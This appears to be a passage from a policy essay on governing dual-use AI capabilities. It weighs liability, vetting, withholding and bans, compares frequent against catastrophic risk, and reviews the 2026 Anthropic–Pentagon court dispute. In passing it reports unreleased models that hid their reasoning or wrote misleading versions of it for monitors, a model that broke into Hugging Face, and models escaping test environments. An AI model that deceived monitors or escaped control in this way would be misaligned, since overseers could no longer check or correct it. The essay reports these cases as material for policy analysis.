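| Open use with liability | Anyone may use the capability, and people who cause harm have to pay for it | Each harm is small enough to compensate, victims can find out who caused it, and nobody is likely to need to take the capability back |
| Conditions on use | Anyone may use it if they follow certain rules, such as labelling a fake or capping what an agent can spend | The danger depends mostly on how people use it, and somebody can check that they follow the rules |
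| Vetted access | Only approved people may use it | Vetting can tell good users from bad ones, and the bad ones can't easily get the same thing elsewhere |
| Withholding | The developer keeps it inside the company | The developer can use it safely and protect it from theft, and people use the delay to prepare |
| Prohibition | Nobody may develop it, or nobody may use it for a certain purpose | Serious risk remains even with approved users, inspectors can detect cheating, and the lost benefits are small compared with the harm |

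A ban can sacrifice less legitimate use than a milder restriction. Banning apps that digitally undress people in photographs removes almost nothing of value, whereas vetting the users of a model that finds software flaws can shut out volunteers who maintain important software. Governments can also combine options, as the EU did when it banned such apps but only set conditions for general image generators.

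A developer that starts by giving only vetted users access to a model can widen access later, but it can't undo the release of the model's weights. This is a good reason to start with the more restrictive option when the evidence is poor, provided that someone is required to review the restriction later.

### Why the average loss is not enough

Suppose that capability A leads to 10,000 frauds a year, each costing $50,000. Capability B does no harm in most years but has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. The numbers are invented, and the average yearly losses are the same:

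*A: 10,000 × $50,000 = $500 million*

*B: 1/200 × $100 billion = $500 million*

A regulator would be wrong to look only at the averages and so spend the same amount on each and use the same kind of control, mainly because it is much easier to learn whether a control works on A.

Capability A causes about 833 frauds a month. If banks introduce a check that prevents a fifth of them, the monthly count falls by about 167. If the frauds are independent, chance alone would typically move the count by only about 29 (the square root of 833), so the regulator could see the improvement within a month or two. It might take longer because real frauds come in waves and criminals look for ways round a new check, but the regulator would still notice a useless check in less than a decade.

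With capability B, the chance of ten years without a disaster is 0.995^10, or about 95%, even if nobody does anything. Suppose that a regulator introduces a control and thinks it equally likely that the control removes the risk completely or has no effect. After ten quiet years, the probability that it works is:

*0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.951) ≈ 51%*

Suppose a regulator thinks a capability is equally likely to carry no risk of disaster or a yearly risk of 1 in 200. A decade without a disaster would raise its confidence that there is no risk only from 50% to 51%. Ruling out the 1 in 200 risk with 95% confidence would take about 600 years without a disaster.

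The two capabilities also differ in who can pay for the damage. A bank can refund a $50,000 fraud, so making banks liable gives them a reason to prevent it. A $100 billion disaster would bankrupt most companies, and shared insurance on the scale of the American nuclear industry's, roughly $16 billion, would cover less than a sixth of it.

The average loss for B is also only as reliable as the guess about its probability. If the real chance is 1 in 2,000, the average loss is $50 million a year, and if it is 1 in 20, the loss is $5 billion. It is reasonable to spend more than the average loss to prevent a disaster, just as households pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. But anyone free to choose the probability can justify almost any restriction, or no restriction at all.

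Frequent harm deserves attention too. Every year, capability A costs 10,000 victims $50,000 each, and some of them lose their savings. Capability B is politically easier to neglect, though, because money spent preventing it will look wasted in most decades.

### Four strategies and their critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who examined election fakes, distrust restrictions based on guessed probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They favour resilience, preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it, over trying to keep the technology away from everyone who might misuse it.

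"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, for example in the email service that scans messages for suspicious links, because a model often can't distinguish a marketing department's request for a persuasive email from a swindler's. It also argues that confining powerful models to a few companies would create single points of failure, and that enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive as models became cheaper to build.

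This suits capability A very well. It is less convincing for B, because recovery can't help people who have already died. The forecast of slow adoption also applies less to attackers, who can try a new tool without the approval a hospital would require. The rise in AI-assisted hacking in autumn 2026 offers some evidence for both sides. Attackers adopted AI quickly, but they used it on known weaknesses that ordinary updates would have fixed.

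*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) emphasizes denying access much more. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They want to keep capabilities that could be used as weapons away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, and developers would protect their model weights and block dangerous requests.

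That can't stop a rival state from building its own models, so the three rely on deterrence between states. They expect that a country will sabotage a rival's project if it sees the rival approaching a decisive advantage in AI, by hacking the project or, if that fails, by attacking its data centres. Fear of such sabotage should discourage any country from racing for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

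The case for denying terrorists access to dangerous capabilities is much stronger than the case for deterring countries by threatening sabotage, because delaying terrorists by even a few months can be valuable. Deterrence by sabotage requires each country to know how close the other's project is to succeeding, which is hard to observe, and bombing a data centre does not destroy a model that somebody has already copied elsewhere. A government that misread the signs could start a war to stop a project that was years from succeeding.

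Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather make attacks harder than decide whom to trust. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", in which the *d* stands for "defensive", "decentralised" and "democratic". People would speed up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Most of these would be worth having even if no attack came, and nobody would need to police every user of AI.

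Critics object that many defensive technologies, such as flaw-finding, are themselves dual-use. Defences also tend to be underfunded because people who don't pay for them still benefit. For example, an office's air filters protect everyone its workers would otherwise have infected, but only the employer pays for them. The most serious problem is that defences take time to deploy, since they have to reach nearly everyone to avoid leaving a gap that an attacker could use.

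In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), Buterin accepted that defensive technology might not be enough if extremely powerful AI arrived within a few years. He suggested liability rules and, if those proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need fresh approval each week from several international bodies. The approval would apply to every chip or to none, so the bodies could not use it to switch off a single country's chips.

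Other campaigners want to halt the most dangerous development before it reaches that point. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. The ban would not affect existing medical and business software.

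If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, vetting its users doesn't help, and a mistake might be impossible to correct. That is a powerful argument for stopping in time, but it is hard to decide where to stop. There is no agreed way to measure how close a model is to superintelligence, and a limit on computing power goes out of date as algorithms improve. A halt that only some countries observed could let the others take the lead, and it would delay cures and other benefits. Chips and better algorithms could accumulate during the halt, making progress very fast once it ended.

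These strategies are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. For a capability like B, restricting access while building defences is probably better than either alone, because defences take time to build and a restriction becomes less effective over time. The strategies differ more in how much power they give to whoever runs them. A register of every advanced chip could give a government a great deal of control over its citizens, whereas vaccines give it little.

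### When the governor is part of the risk

Congress separated nuclear regulation from promotion because of a conflict of interest. AI raises the same conflict, since a government that decides who may use a model may also want it for weapons or surveillance. A developer that limits what its customers can do with a model also has power, and voters can't remove the developer. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic involved both problems.

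American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that would permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree to drop them. He threatened either to name it a supply-chain risk or to use an emergency production law to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

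Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to be trusted with lethal decisions, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, he argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because AI makes possible things that lawmakers had not foreseen. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that the company supported military AI and had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. Anthropic also said that operational decisions belong to the military and that its exceptions concerned only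 broad areas of use.

The Pentagon objected to a private company setting limits on a military that answers to an elected president. Its spokesman, Parnell, said it would not "let ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, Common Dreams reported. The Pentagon also had a practical concern, that commanders need to know a tool will work when they need it. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court recounts that the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed over whether their contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way abroad.

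Two courts have reached opposite conclusions, each about a different law.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic rejected a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Whether Claude was a security risk | The Pentagon had no real basis for fearing sabotage | Claude's built-in restrictions had already blocked some government tasks |

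In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked the wider bans. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The limits on military use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating after calling the company a threat, which made the fear of sabotage hard to believe.

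The majority in Washington interpreted the timing differently. According to an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had publicly called for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon kept buying from it. The Pentagon acted only after the contract talks collapsed. The judges also took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

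The judges in Washington disagreed mainly over whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 law they applied covers the risk that somebody may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that motive was irrelevant, so restrictions that a supplier imposes openly could count. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant hostile acts carried out by deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the majority's reading could turn ordinary licence terms into a security risk. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but the concern applies to any supplier that limits how customers use its product.

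On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands in the meantime.

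The Pentagon's worry about reliability is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do, but a poor reason to stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work. The worry would also apply to any replacement model from Anthropic's competitors. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon also had a much milder remedy available, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

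Anthropic's refusal did not settle whether the military would use AI for either purpose. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks. One supplier's conditions protect the public only if the customer can't get the same capability without accepting them.

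An act of Congress that restricted both uses would bind every supplier and each new administration. It would also remove the Pentagon's fair objection that an unelected company was making the decision. But a law against secret surveillance needs judges or inspectors with access to secret programmes, or nobody will know whether the government is obeying it.

### Keeping a model inside the company

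Developers also decide for everyone else when they withhold a model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were hard or impossible to control in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

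The staff disagree about what to do. Some expect researchers to find a technical solution, and others think the companies should stop training new models. A third possibility is to keep the strongest models for internal use and let outsiders benefit through narrower products, for instance in science and mathematics, so that withholding a model doesn't mean giving up everything it can do.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and the article includes no test results that an outsider could check. Still, the companies did not dismiss the problem. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that it had already delayed training one recent model to improve security. Its spokesperson added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

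That reply is right, because withholding a model protects mainly against outside users and does not stop the model from evading its own developer's controls. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July had not been released either. Someone may also try to steal the weights, and a company that lets an unreliable model write code or train its successor may build the same faults into later systems.

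Withholding a model also makes a company more powerful and harder to monitor. Only the company can use the model, and outside researchers can't look for its faults. Some employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety, and outsiders would struggle to tell if they did. California's frontier law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the developers write those assessments themselves, so someone independent also needs access to the models and the authority to report problems.

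### Setting conditions for changing course

Any of these decisions may turn out to be wrong, or right for only a few months. Each should therefore state from the start what evidence would justify loosening or tightening it, who has to act on that evidence, and when the decision expires. If these terms are left until the evidence arrives, a developer that has spent a billion dollars on a model will be tempted to reinterpret a bad test result, and officials will be tempted to keep a power they have got used to.

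For a capability like A, regulators can judge a safeguard by whether it reduces the harm. If frauds fall after banks introduce a check, the regulator keeps it, and if they don't, the regulator tries another. China suspended its stock market trading halts within four days of introducing them because they were visibly making things worse.

For a capability like B, regulators have to judge safeguards by tests and near misses. If skilled testers try 300 times to get round a safeguard and always fail, regulators can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 attempt in 100 would succeed, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. Such testing takes weeks rather than centuries. The estimate holds only if real attackers resemble the testers and the attempts are independent, so the testers should include people with different skills and methods. A near miss, such as a model escaping its test environment without doing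 damage, should count as evidence against a control.

For vetted access to a model that finds software flaws, the conditions might look like this. The numbers are only illustrations.

| If this happens | Then |
|---|---|
| For six months, maintainers fix 90% of serious flaws within 30 days of a report | The developer admits more users |
| Attackers use an approved account to break into a company | The developer suspends similar accounts until it has fixed the vetting |
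| Someone releases an open-weight model that is equally capable | The developer drops limits that now hinder only defenders, and the government spends more on repairs |
| Two years pass | The restriction ends unless the regulator publishes reasons to renew it |

It makes sense to require less evidence for tightening a restriction than for loosening one if the loosening is permanent. A developer can suspend an account on suspicion and restore it the next day, but it should have strong evidence before it publishes weights, which it cannot recall. Governments should also need strong evidence before they gain permanent powers. An emergency order that expires after 90 days lets officials act on weak evidence, which a court or legislature can examine before anyone extends the order.
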